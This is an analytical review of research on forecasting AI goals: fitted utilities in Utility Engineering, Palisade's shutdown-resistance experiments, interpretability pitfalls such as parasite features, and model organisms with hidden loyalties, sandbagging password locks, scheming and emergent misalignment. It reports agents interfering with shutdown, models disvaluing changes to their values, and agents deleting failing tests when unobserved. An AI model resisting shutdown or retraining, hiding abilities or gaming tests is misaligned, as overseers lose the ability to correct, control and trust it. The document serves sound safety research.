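Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested a restricted claim of this kind on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then showed each model pairs of outcomes and asked it to reply with the letter of the one it preferred. Each pair was shown in both orders, and the answers were combined into a probability that the model would prefer one outcome to the other.

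They then fitted a utility function in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and some random variation, with variance σ²(x):

P(x preferred to y) = F((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

F is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average 84% of the time. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, so a function that predicts the choices from one average and one variance per outcome is much simpler than a list of the choices for every pair.

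The fit was better for larger models. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing at random within each pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results.

Another experiment used 20 small scenarios in which one situation made a later outcome more or less likely. The larger models tended to value the earlier situations as a means to the later outcomes. This pattern disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. This check shows that their method doesn't find the pattern in just any data.

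These results are good evidence that the model's answers aren't random, but much weaker evidence about why they are consistent. A language model may have a stable ranking of outcomes that guides everything it does, or it may have learned to answer surveys as a consistent character would, with a ranking that has little effect when it writes code or uses tools. Both descriptions predict few cycles. Combining the two orders also hides information, because a model that always picks the first option gets the same 50% as one that is indifferent.

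Mazeika and colleagues' results partly separate these descriptions. When they asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. The ranking therefore predicts more than one-letter answers, but it often fails even when the model only has to name something. They also showed that a simple calculation on a network's internal activity could predict the fitted utilities. As with the theorem about world models, this doesn't show that the network uses the information to choose actions.

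The same caution applies to the most widely quoted results. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They add that the model might deny this preference if asked directly. Neither the calculation nor a denial would show how an agent built on GPT-4o would divide a medical budget between two countries, so researchers would have to test that by giving it a budget to divide.

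Larger models also tended to give lower utility to futures in which their strong preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show present models actively resisting changes to their values, though the pattern could suggest that the models would resist retraining.

### A procedure for separating rivals

A forecaster should first list the descriptions that fit the known behaviour, including at least one that involves no goal, such as a learned habit. The forecaster should then work out what each description predicts for various inputs within the context of use. If two descriptions never disagree there, the forecaster can treat them as one; otherwise, the forecaster should test the system on an input for which their predictions are far apart.

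Suppose one description predicts that an agent will resist shutdown in 80% of runs, and another predicts 5%. A single run in which the agent complies is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 times as likely under the second description, and three independent runs with that result are about 107 times as likely. On an input where the predictions were 80% and 75%, it would take far more runs to distinguish the two descriptions as clearly.

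The forecaster has to fix these predictions in advance. Otherwise, by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, someone who favours a particular goal can always make it fit the behaviour by changing the planner. If an agent that supposedly wants to stay on accepts shutdown, that person can say the agent was confused or was waiting for a better opportunity. Either might be true, but each is a new description that needs its own predictions.

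The new input should also change as little else as possible. If a longer and more formal instruction makes an agent comply, this may be because the instruction was clearer or because it made the situation look more like a test. Outright contradictions between descriptions are sometimes easier to find by looking inside the network.

### The shutdown experiments of 2025

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, gave language-model agents a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the agents learned that the computer would shut down before they could finish. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. With an added instruction to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

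This could be a sign of self-preservation, but the agent also had two instructions that it couldn't both follow: to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent this. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, investigated the conflict in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). At least three descriptions fit Palisade's first results, and they make different predictions for other inputs:

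| Description | Told that shutdown takes priority over the task | No task left, and no instruction about shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| It wants to stay on | Resists | Resists |
| It wants to finish the task, whatever else it is told | Resists | Does nothing |
| It follows instructions but doesn't know which comes first | Complies | Does nothing |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the first of these inputs by telling the agents that allowing the shutdown took priority, even if this left problems unfinished. Resistance disappeared in o3, in OpenAI's smaller o4-mini and in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also read Gemini's written reasoning and found that the model treated finishing the problems as its main goal and the shutdown as an obstacle.

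The result is strong evidence that these three models have no desire to stay on, or to finish the task, that overrides clear instructions. It doesn't rule out a weaker desire to stay on that clear instructions would override. The second input in the table would test for this weaker desire, because the agent would have no task to finish and no order to obey. By the rule of three, 100 runs without resistance would be compatible with a resistance rate of up to about 3%.

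Palisade's researchers then tested more models and wordings. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), they reported that some models, in some conditions, interfered in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. Clearer and more emphatic instructions affected the rate, as the third description predicts. But the rate also depended on how strongly the prompt suggested self-preservation, which that description doesn't predict. Either a desire to stay on or a habit of continuing the story the prompt suggests could explain this.

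One result fits none of the three descriptions well. The models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Developers generally intend the system prompt to carry more weight than the user's message, so an agent that only needed to know which instruction took priority should have obeyed it more often in the system prompt.

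A company that wants to know whether its coding agent will stop on command doesn't need to explain all of this. If the system prompt will always say that shutdown takes priority, the company should test that wording, in that position, while the agent is doing the kind of work customers give it. It needs to find out what the agent would do with no instructions and no task only if customers might put the agent in that situation.

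## Matching a model's parts to a network's internals

When several descriptions fit a network's behaviour, researchers with access to its internals can also study how it produces its output. Mechanistic interpretability looks for simple algorithms in the workings of neural networks. A mechanistic explanation has to specify both the algorithm and where in the network it runs (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*).

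A correct explanation of a network as an algorithm would be very useful to a forecaster, who could use the algorithm to predict what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs or after someone changes one of its parts. But false explanations can pass a common test based on causal abstraction, a theory under which a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm.

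### Two ways to add three numbers

A network that always outputs the sum of three numbers, a, b and c, might calculate a + b and then add c, or b + c and then add a. Both algorithms give the same output for every input, so it is impossible to tell from inputs and outputs alone which one the network uses.

We can draw each algorithm as a causal graph, with a node for every quantity and arrows showing what each quantity depends on. In one graph, a and b lead to a node S = a + b, and S and c lead to the output. In the other, b and c lead to a node T = b + c, and a and T lead to the output. A graph also predicts what happens if we override a node's value. If we set S to 7, the output is 7 + c, whatever a and b are.

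Researchers can do the same to the network. Each unit in a network produces a number, its activation, when the network processes an input. Suppose the researchers suspect that one unit holds a partial sum. They choose a base input of (2, 3, 1), which adds up to 6, and a source input of (3, 4, 6), which adds up to 13. They run the network on the source and note the unit's activation. Then they run it on the base, but insert the activation from the source. This swap is an interchange intervention, and its result depends on what the unit holds:

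| What the unit holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 7 + 1 = 8 |
| b + c | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| b alone | 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 |
| The whole sum | 13 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |

An output of 8 supports the algorithm that starts with a + b, and an output of 12 supports the one that starts with b + c. The researchers have to choose inputs for which the two algorithms predict different outputs. If the source were (3, 4, 2), both would predict 8, and the swap would not show which is right.

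One swap could give the predicted output by chance, so researchers try many pairs of inputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

### The alignment map

Networks often spread a variable over several units. Suppose one unit holds x = S + 3c, another holds y = S − c, and the network outputs their average, S + c. Neither unit holds S by itself, but (x + 3y)/4 equals S, and (x − y)/4 equals c. A conversion like this, from activations to the variables of an algorithm, is called an alignment map. It has to be reversible because researchers alter the variables and must then turn them back into activations before the network can continue.

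For the base input, x is 8 and y is 4, so S is 5 and c is 1. The researchers replace S with 7, its value for the source input, and leave c alone. Converting back gives x = 10 and y = 6, and the network outputs their average, 8, as the algorithm predicts.

Nobody knows the right map for a real network in advance. In distributed alignment search, researchers choose an algorithm and a layer of the network, then train a map until the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions, keeping the network's weights fixed. They then measure how often the outputs match on new pairs of inputs. The search adjusts the map only to get the outputs right, so it doesn't separately check that the network normally uses the variable the way the algorithm does.

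### Several explanations for one network

Even a perfect match doesn't rule out other algorithms. Suppose three units hold a, b and c, and the output unit adds them all at once. If researchers swap the units for a and b together, the output is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which matches an algorithm that calculates a + b first. If they swap the units for b and c together, the output is 2 + 4 + 6 = 12, which matches an algorithm that calculates b + c first. Both algorithms therefore match the network perfectly, each at a different pair of units, although the network calculates neither partial sum.

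*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets fixed standards of validity. Researchers often first find a circuit, a part of the network that can reproduce its output on a task, and then look for an algorithm that the circuit carries out. In small-scale experiments, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues found that explanations were not unique at any stage of this process. Several algorithms could match the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

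Like the ambiguity of goals given behaviour, this does no harm to a forecaster who only wants to predict the output.

A network can also lack the information that one of the algorithms needs. Suppose a layer has only two units, which hold a + b and c. The inputs (2, 3, 1) and (3, 2, 1) then produce identical activations, but b + c is 4 for the first and 3 for the second. No map can recover b + c from these activations, so the algorithm that needs it can't match that layer. The researchers would then have a much better reason to accept the algorithm that starts with a + b.

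### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under mild assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex. A match found with no limit on the map's complexity is therefore uninformative.

One assumption is input-injectivity: in every layer, different inputs always produce different activations. The layer with only two units breaks this assumption because it gives (2, 3, 1) and (3, 2, 1) the same activations. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks used in most language models, almost certainly satisfy it before training, if we ignore computer rounding. Another assumption is output-surjectivity: for each possible output, every layer has some pattern of activations that would produce it. In the adding network,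 some pattern would have to produce 8, another 12, and so on. The network also needs enough units, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's nodes, and it must be possible to number the inputs one by one, as it is for text.

The proof shows how the map itself can produce the match. Because the activations identify the input, the map can use a lookup table to give each of the algorithm's variables its value for that input. After a swap, the variables often form a combination that no real input would produce. The map can assign that combination to any unused activations, including ones that make the network output what the algorithm predicts. Output-surjectivity guarantees that such activations exist.

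The researchers also tested whether training finds such maps, since the theorem shows only what maps can exist. Their main test with language models used sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The networks came from Pythia, a family of small language models, and had 31 million to 410 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

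The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover untrained networks, which have random weights and can't do the task. Yet with a flexible map, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% on untrained networks of every size. The researchers could also match the algorithm to the two smallest networks after training, although these never learned the task. Oddly, the match was worse for them than for untrained networks of the same size.

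The results over the course of training are more encouraging. The largest network began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map, with eight layers, matched almost perfectly at every stage, so its accuracy was no evidence of what the network had learned. Maps with one or two layers matched perfectly only later in training. A linear map, in which each variable is a weighted sum of activations, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained network, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the network's own performance.

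A match may not count even if a linear map can achieve it, because the map may have learned part of the task too. The linear map sometimes scored higher on the task than the network did. The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, which are too simple to contain an arbitrary lookup table, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument.

Linear maps can also miss variables that a network represents. Other researchers have found language models that represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers along a helix, and a weighted sum may not capture such shapes. A more flexible map might capture them, but it may also find variables that the network doesn't represent. This trade-off is called the non-linear representation dilemma.

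The choice of map also affects where an algorithm seems to run. In another experiment, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. Linear maps found the algorithm's variables much less accurately in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested that the variables were in the earlier layers. With flexible maps, this difference disappeared.

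### Parasite features

Restricting the search to linear maps does not rule out false matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can join two unrelated directions (weighted combinations of activations) in a network. One direction only tracks a feature of the input, and the other changes the output. They call the resulting false variable a parasite feature.

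Their thought experiment uses a rule that English doesn't have: a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, as in "the man is" but "the woman are". They copy a language model that gets ordinary grammar right and add one unit to the copy. The unit is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, but it has no outgoing connections, so the copy gives the same output as the original for every input.

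Now suppose that some direction in the network controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Say it is at −3 for both "the man" and "the woman", and the verb becomes plural if it rises above 0. With a linear map, a swap changes the activations h as follows:

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

Here r is the direction in which the map reads the variable, and w is the direction in which it writes the change. The map can read gender from the inert unit, then write the change to that unit and twice the change to the direction that controls the verb. If the base is "the man" and the source is "the woman", the gender reading rises by 2, so the verb direction rises by 4, from −3 to 1. The verb becomes plural, as the false rule predicts. If both subjects are masculine, neither the reading nor the verb changes.

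Real networks have no such artificial unit, but many of their directions separate inputs by some feature, with readings that vary a little within each group. Suppose the readings lie between 0.9 and 1.1 for feminine subjects and between −1.1 and −0.9 for masculine ones. Two subjects of different gender then differ by at least 1.8, and two of the same gender by at most 0.2. The map has to multiply the reading by more than 3/1.8 (about 1.7) to change the verb when the genders differ, and by less than 3/0.2 (15) to leave it alone when they match, so any factor between 1.7 and 15 works.

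Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map always exists if the groups are far enough apart compared with the variation within each group. Researchers have usually used rotations in distributed alignment search. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, and it can produce a parasite feature only under stricter conditions.

To see whether this happens in practice, they used a map slightly more flexible than a rotation, which adds a linear change to two of the rotated numbers. They trained it on 400 pairs of sentences to fit the false rule about gender, and tested it on 50 others. It worked in Pythia-1b, which has about a billion parameters. In Qwen2-1.5b, swaps at the best layer raised the odds of the verb form the rule predicts by a factor of about 17, compared with about 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both maps reached a factor of about 12, so the rotation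 may have found a parasite feature there too, though the researchers leave this open.

They then changed the two numbers step by step and recorded Pythia-1b's output. Masculine and feminine subjects differed along one direction, but the verb changed along a perpendicular one. For the real English rule, that singular subjects take singular verbs, the same direction separated the subjects and changed the verb. This difference suggests that the gender variable was an artefact of the map.

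The false rule wouldn't mislead anyone, because the network's outputs contradict it whenever no swap is made. A parasite feature is more likely to mislead researchers when the proposed algorithm is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, gets about 99% of two-digit additions right, and a natural guess is that it carries a one as people do. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry, but 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If the guess is right and researchers insert the carry value from 18 + 11 while the model processes 27 + 64, it should answer 81.

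Earlier researchers couldn't find this variable with rotations, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. It worked every time, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible method of addition uses a carry to add 7, so the success with 10 is poor evidence that the model uses this variable to add 10.

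They also removed the two numbers from the model's activations. Its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random directions. If every ones digit is equally common, 45% of such additions need a carry, so losing the carry should have caused far more errors. This is strong evidence that the model didn't depend on those two numbers, though not proof, since networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model may still represent a carry in a way that the map did not capture.

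The same mistake could affect a safety claim. Suppose developers suspect that their coding agent deletes failing tests unless it recognises an evaluation. Its network probably has one direction that differs between evaluations and ordinary work, and another that affects whether it deletes tests. A map could combine these two directions, and the swaps would then seem to confirm the suspicion even if the agent behaves the same way in both settings.

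### The defence of the method

In an earlier debate about a similar problem, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that a swap can create an illusion by combining a direction that later layers ignore with one that is normally inactive. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, some of whom had helped develop distributed alignment search, replied that using an ignored direction isn't a fault in itself. If a network stored a real variable in ten units but the next layer read only five of them, swapping all ten would still be a proper intervention on that variable. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argued that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they count as illusions depends on how causality is defined.

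This is a good answer to the claim that any use of an ignored direction makes an explanation false. It is less convincing against parasite features, because their input direction may have a real use elsewhere in the network. The objection is that the map connects two things that the network keeps separate, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues admit that "separate" is hard to define inside a network. Their evidence is clearest for gender and verbs, where English grammar settles the question, and less direct for the carry.

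Defenders can also point out that the theorem about unrestricted maps describes an extreme case of overfitting. It doesn't guarantee that researchers could learn such a map from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with names absent from training, accuracy was low.

Interventions are still better evidence than matching outputs, as tests on artificial systems by Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues showed. A failed match is also informative, as long as the conclusion is limited to the type of map tested. The method is still worth using even though it can give false positives, but high accuracy alone isn't enough to show that a network implements an algorithm.

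Applying the method to a frontier agent would be harder than any of these experiments. Researchers need a precise algorithm to test, as well as access to the network's activations. They know several algorithms for adding two numbers, but they have no comparably precise account of how an agent decides to delete a failing test.

### Checks that make a match informative

Researchers should choose the type of map before they see the results, and justify the choice. Otherwise they can keep making the map more flexible until the algorithm fits. If they try several types, they should report the accuracy of each, because a match that appears only with the most flexible map is much weaker evidence than one that appears with a simple map.

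They should also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If it reaches 100% there as well, researchers can't use the trained network's result to learn what training produced. The linear maps for the sentences about Juana and Kristi would do well on this check, because they came close to a perfect match only after training. A parasite feature might also pass, since it can depend on directions that the network acquired in training. Researchers can detect one by searching for an algorithm they know to be false, such as a carry that adds 7. They can also try the method on a model organism whose mechanism they already know.

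The inputs used to measure accuracy should differ from the training inputs in a way that matters. New sentences with familiar names didn't expose the flexible maps, but new names did. Even this check can miss a parasite feature. In another experiment by Sutter, Yao and colleagues, a map used a sentence's topic (food or entertainment) to control whether Llama described the sentence's sentiment as positive or negative. The test sentences contained nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, yet the swaps still made the intended label about 37 times as likely relative to the other.

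The most useful check for a forecaster is to use the match to make a prediction that past outputs couldn't support, then test it without using the map. Suppose the adding network stores any partial sum above 100 as 100. If it adds a + b first, the input (60, 50, −20) will make it store 100 instead of 110 and output 80. If it adds b + c first, it will correctly output 90. A forecaster couldn't predict this error from a record of small sums, but can test for it by running the network normally.

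If the suspected explanation of the coding agent's behaviour is right, ordinary sessions that happen to look like evaluations will contain fewer deletions than similar sessions that don't. Developers can compare the two without using the network's activations. If there are enough sessions to detect a difference and the deletion rates are the same, they should doubt the explanation, even if its interchange-intervention accuracy is close to 100%.

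## Training a stand-in system that has the suspected flaw

Suppose a company suspects that its coding agent has a hidden loyalty, such as a habit of choosing one supplier's software even when a competitor's would suit the customer better. The agent's denial would prove little, and the company may have too few records of such choices to see a pattern. Researchers can train another model, called a model organism, to have this loyalty and then study it. They know the model organism has the flaw because they put it there. What they can conclude about the real agent depends on why they built the model organism and how it acquired the flaw.

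### What each type can show

Ward (2026), in *Three types of model organism*, distinguishes worst-case, natural and constructed organisms, which support different claims:

| Type | How researchers make it | Claim it can support | What the claim also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | They make the flaw as hard as possible to find or remove | A method that works on the organism will work on a real system with the flaw | A reason to think the organism is at least as difficult as the real case |
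| Natural | They make a plausible change to ordinary training and see what happens | Ordinary training can produce the flaw | Evidence that real training resembles the experiment |
| Constructed | They train directly for the flaw, by any method that works | A hypothesis about how a system with the flaw would behave | The same behaviour in organisms made in independent ways |

A password-locked model is a worst-case stand-in for a system that hides an ability. Its makers train it to do badly at some task unless the prompt contains a password, and other researchers try to bring out the hidden ability without the password. A method that works on a model built to resist it should also work on a real system that hides an ability less thoroughly.

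To make a natural organism, researchers might reward a model whenever a monitoring program rates its written reasoning highly, then check whether the reasoning still reveals misbehaviour. A company could plausibly train a product that way. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained one of its constructed organisms using a written specification for scheming, which nobody would do with a product. That experiment may suggest what a scheming system would do, but it is not evidence that ordinary training leads to scheming.

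Readers of Ward's essay pointed out that worst-case and constructed organisms look alike, since researchers train directly for the flaw in both. They differ in how researchers use them, and the same disloyal coding agent could serve either purpose. Someone testing a detection method wants the agent to hide its disloyalty at least as well as any real agent would. Someone predicting when a disloyal agent would reveal itself needs it to hide about as well as a real one.

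Another reader objected that researchers only hope a worst case is harder than the real one, which is a poor basis for security. The reader argued that a model organism can show that a failure exists but can't rule one out. Ward replied that researchers should have good reason to believe the organism is harder. That is fair in principle, but such a reason is difficult to give because an organism can be hard for one method and easy for another. Suppose researchers train the disloyal agent until it denies its loyalty in every interview. Questioning will then rarely expose it. But the training may have left an unusually clear trace in the network, so a method that inspects activations could find this loyalty easily and still miss one that a real agent had picked up from a few biased examples scattered through its training data.

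### Fruit flies, yeast and common ancestors

Biologists have used stand-ins of this kind for more than a century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), the US National Institutes of Health drew up an official list of model organisms in 2000 that included the mouse, the zebrafish and the fruit fly. Philosophers disagree about why results from these species apply to others.

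Levy and Currie (2015) argue in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models* that a model organism is a sample of a wider class. Scientists build a theoretical model, such as a set of equations for predator and prey fish, and can draw conclusions from it about real fish only through known similarities between the two. A fruit fly already belongs to the class of sexually reproducing species, and biologists have grounds for extrapolating from it to other members without comparing every mechanism.

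Circumstantial evidence can support extending a finding from one species to others. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how nerve impulses arise by studying a squid. They expected the same mechanism elsewhere because sodium and potassium were already known to have similar effects on the nerves of many other animals. Shared ancestry can also support such an inference. Biologists have not been able to measure the metabolism of a live colossal squid, so they estimated it from smaller squid of the same family, assuming that all of them had inherited a similar metabolism.

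Sartori (2023), in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, answers that being a sample isn't enough. Researchers also need a translation key from the organism to its target, an idea taken from the philosophers Roman Frigg and James Nguyen. Some keys are simple, such as adjusting a drug dose for body weight, but others are more complicated. The protein that does most to fold chromosomes in vertebrates is present at only 28% of the corresponding boundaries in fruit flies, where other proteins probably matter more. Biologists applying results about flies to humans therefore have to match the proteins by function. Sartori compares the key to the legend of a treasure map, because people have to know what the map means before they can ask whether the treasure is there. He thinks that model organisms and theoretical models differ only by degree, because every inference from a stand-in relies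 on background assumptions.

For AI, the two views lead to much the same advice. Levy and Currie accept that an organism can also serve as a theoretical model. One of their examples is yeast that researchers selected for large size until the cells formed clumps, to study how multicellular life might begin. The researchers didn't consider the result especially relevant to yeast. A network trained to be disloyal is more like this yeast than like a fly caught on a windowsill. So on either view, researchers have to say which features of the network correspond to which features of the real agent, and give evidence for the match.

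Researchers can't rely on ancestry for that evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that when neural networks stand in for animals, the lack of a shared evolutionary history makes it unclear which species the results should apply to. Two AI systems can have a common ancestor, in a sense, if developers trained both from the same base network, and both may then have inherited the same knowledge of programming. But researchers added the loyalty to the organism afterwards, and if the commercial agent has a loyalty too, it arose separately. Biologists call traits that arose separately homoplastic. The wings of bats and birds are an example, and the animals' distant common ancestor is no reason to assume that their wings are built alike.

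Researchers would need a real disloyal agent to check directly whether a model organism, the stand-in trained to have the flaw, resembles one. This problem is known as the extrapolator's circle, and it leaves them with circumstantial evidence. They can give several model organisms the same flaw by different methods and see how much the organisms have in common. If the organisms differ widely, a real agent with the flaw could differ from all of them.

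### One quirk, seven methods

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained stand-in models, or model organisms, with three harmless quirks. Some treat eight false facts about baking cakes as true, some favour Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and some mention submarines in any military discussion. The researchers first built 54 organisms, and later 61, from two small networks with about a billion parameters each.

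The researchers used seven training methods. Three added the quirk after ordinary training, using example conversations, documents such as news articles that contain the quirk indirectly, or pairs of replies from which the network learns to prefer one to the other (direct preference optimisation). Three more did the same but mixed in an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, the researchers ran a full stage of preference training of the kind developers use, but changed or added less than 2.5% of its roughly 378,000 pairs, in an attempt to imitate a quirk that arises during ordinary training.

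A quirk is easier to detect in an organism that shows it more often, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often when its subject came up, usually to within five percentage points. They then tried several tools for looking inside networks, including an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain words about another network's activations. They gave the oracle activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk, and another language model tried to work out the quirk from the oracle's answers.

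How well the tools worked depended strongly on the training method. Among the original 54 organisms, the highest score for a quirk was between 1.2 and 20.4 times the lowest, depending on the quirk and the tool. The realistic method usually produced one of the two hardest organisms for the oracle, but otherwise the ranking of methods changed with the quirk and the base network. Mixing in unrelated data made quirks clearly harder for the oracle to find in two of eight comparisons, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. When the researchers generated new training data for the submarine quirk using the same method, the quirk became harder to find. Shuffling the order of the data changed little, so the differences are probably not just chance, although the researchers could check this for only one quirk.

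The largest drop came from distillation, in which a "student" network learns from the outputs of a "teacher". The researchers trained 96 students on replies from their organisms. The oracle revealed the quirk 41.1% of the time in organisms trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in students that showed it equally often. It did so 5.6% of the time in students whose teachers had learned from pairs of replies. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of the original training data leaves a trace in the teacher, which students don't pick up because they learn only from the teacher's ordinary replies.

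Testing the oracle on only one kind of organism would therefore have given a success rate of about 41%, 16% or 6%, depending on the kind, even though the quirks looked the same from outside. Medical researchers take a similar risk when they accept an animal because it has the right symptoms, without reproducing the cause of the disease. The animal may be good enough for testing a treatment of the symptoms, but it is a poor guide to where in the body the cause lies.

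The study's networks were tiny by current standards, and liking Italian food is very different from deceiving a developer. The tools also worked best when researchers could compare the organism with a version that lacked the quirk, which auditors of a frontier system often don't have. The exact percentages shouldn't be applied to larger systems. But the study is strong evidence against assuming that success on one organism will carry over to another with the same flaw, and anyone who thinks it would in frontier systems still has to show it.

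### What else the training changed

Training a model to have a flaw can also damage it in unrelated ways. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), an informal report on two to three weeks of work, compared public model organisms with the networks they came from. Some belonged to AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden flaws, such as secret loyalties, for testing auditing methods.

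Almost every organism had less consistent preferences than its original network, according to the coherence measure from *Utility Engineering*. Most still did well on a standard test of general knowledge, but they followed instructions less reliably. One AuditBench model, trained to defer to users, formatted its reasoning correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%.

Several organisms also repeated material from the invented documents used to train them, which were about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. When researchers asked a model trained to flatter users what had inspired a book's author, it replied that it was PRISM-4's way of communicating. Of 18,584 completions from one group of organisms, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or the fictional laboratory behind it. In a sample of 300 such mentions, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the model's hidden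 flaw as established fact.

Multiplying these figures (0.152 × 0.41 × 0.5) suggests that about 3% of all completions gave the flaw away for no reason. If completions were independent, a reader of 100 would have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one that did. A commercial agent that had become disloyal by accident would probably never have read documents describing its own disloyalty, so it would have no such descriptions to repeat. An auditing method that relies on these leaks could therefore do very well on the organisms, which are supposed to be a worst case, and still fail on the agent.

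One of AuditBench's authors replied that the team had trained its models without reasoning, in a format that left out the usual reasoning markers, and that this probably explains the broken reasoning. The team had also made little use of the affected models, which it built from Qwen, and had based its main results on models built from Llama. This is a good explanation of the reasoning failures, but it doesn't explain the leaks. However, Arcadia Alignment counted the leaks in Qwen models, so the 15.2% figure may not apply to the Llama models behind AuditBench's main results.

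Another commenter thought several of the measures were badly chosen. Arcadia's researchers had checked how well each model predicted ordinary web text, which the commenter considered a poor test of a model trained for conversation. The commenter also argued that a model trained to flatter or write poetically should follow instructions less exactly, and that the drops in general-knowledge scores were mostly small. The commenter accepted that the drop in coherence might be real and that the flaws were too conspicuous for testing auditors, but saw no problem for some other kinds of research. This seems right by Parker's standard of adequacy for a purpose, since a model that keeps mentioning PRISM-4 is a poor test for an auditor but could still be useful for studying how flattery affects users.

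In the same discussion, a small independent team reported that leaks are widespread in public model organisms outside AuditBench, and described a way to find them. An auditor gives the organism the openings of many texts and lets it continue them. The auditor then ranks the continuations by how much less probable they are under a trusted reference model than under the organism. Ordinary sentences are about equally probable under both models, but a passage the organism memorised during training is improbable only under the reference model, so it ranks near the top. For many organisms, continuations that revealed the flaw were often among the top 10 or the top 100. In newer results that the team had not yet published, an auditor with this tool detected AuditBench's flaws 73% of the time on average, more than with any other tool tested so far. The team warns that leaks can make tools look better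 than they are, and suggests that organisms built to test auditors should withstand this method.

Biologists have had a comparable problem with laboratory mice. Breeders keep the mice in such controlled conditions that the animals can become less like the patients they stand for, so some researchers now expose them to microbes again.

### Flaws that nobody trained for

Natural organisms avoid some of these problems because researchers don't train for the flaw itself. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), researchers trained three organisms, one each on narrow data about medicine, finance and sports. They gave each organism 168 prompts about other subjects and collected eight answers per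 prompt. The medical organism gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial one 34.5% and the sports one 27.3%.

These results are good evidence that narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour. They don't show how often this happens in commercial products, whose developers try to keep bad examples out of the training data and usually also train for safety.

Ward argues that if organisms constructed by several independent methods behave alike, we can be more confident that a real system would too. The three similar rates add little confidence of this kind, because three sets of narrow data used in the same way are hardly independent methods. Earlier researchers had found that the direction in a network's activations that goes with misalignment was much the same whatever the training data. The cosine similarity was mostly above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and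 0 means unrelated ones. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) made a more demanding comparison and again found high similarity among models trained on advice or general conversation, but the similarity between these models and ones trained on code was low and sometimes negative.

The researchers then took a model trained on bad medical advice and removed its own misalignment direction, which reduced its misbehaviour. Removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code from the medical-advice model increased its misbehaviour. Both models misbehave broadly, so a forecaster can reasonably expect broad misbehaviour after either kind of training. But a fix developed on one model could make the other worse.

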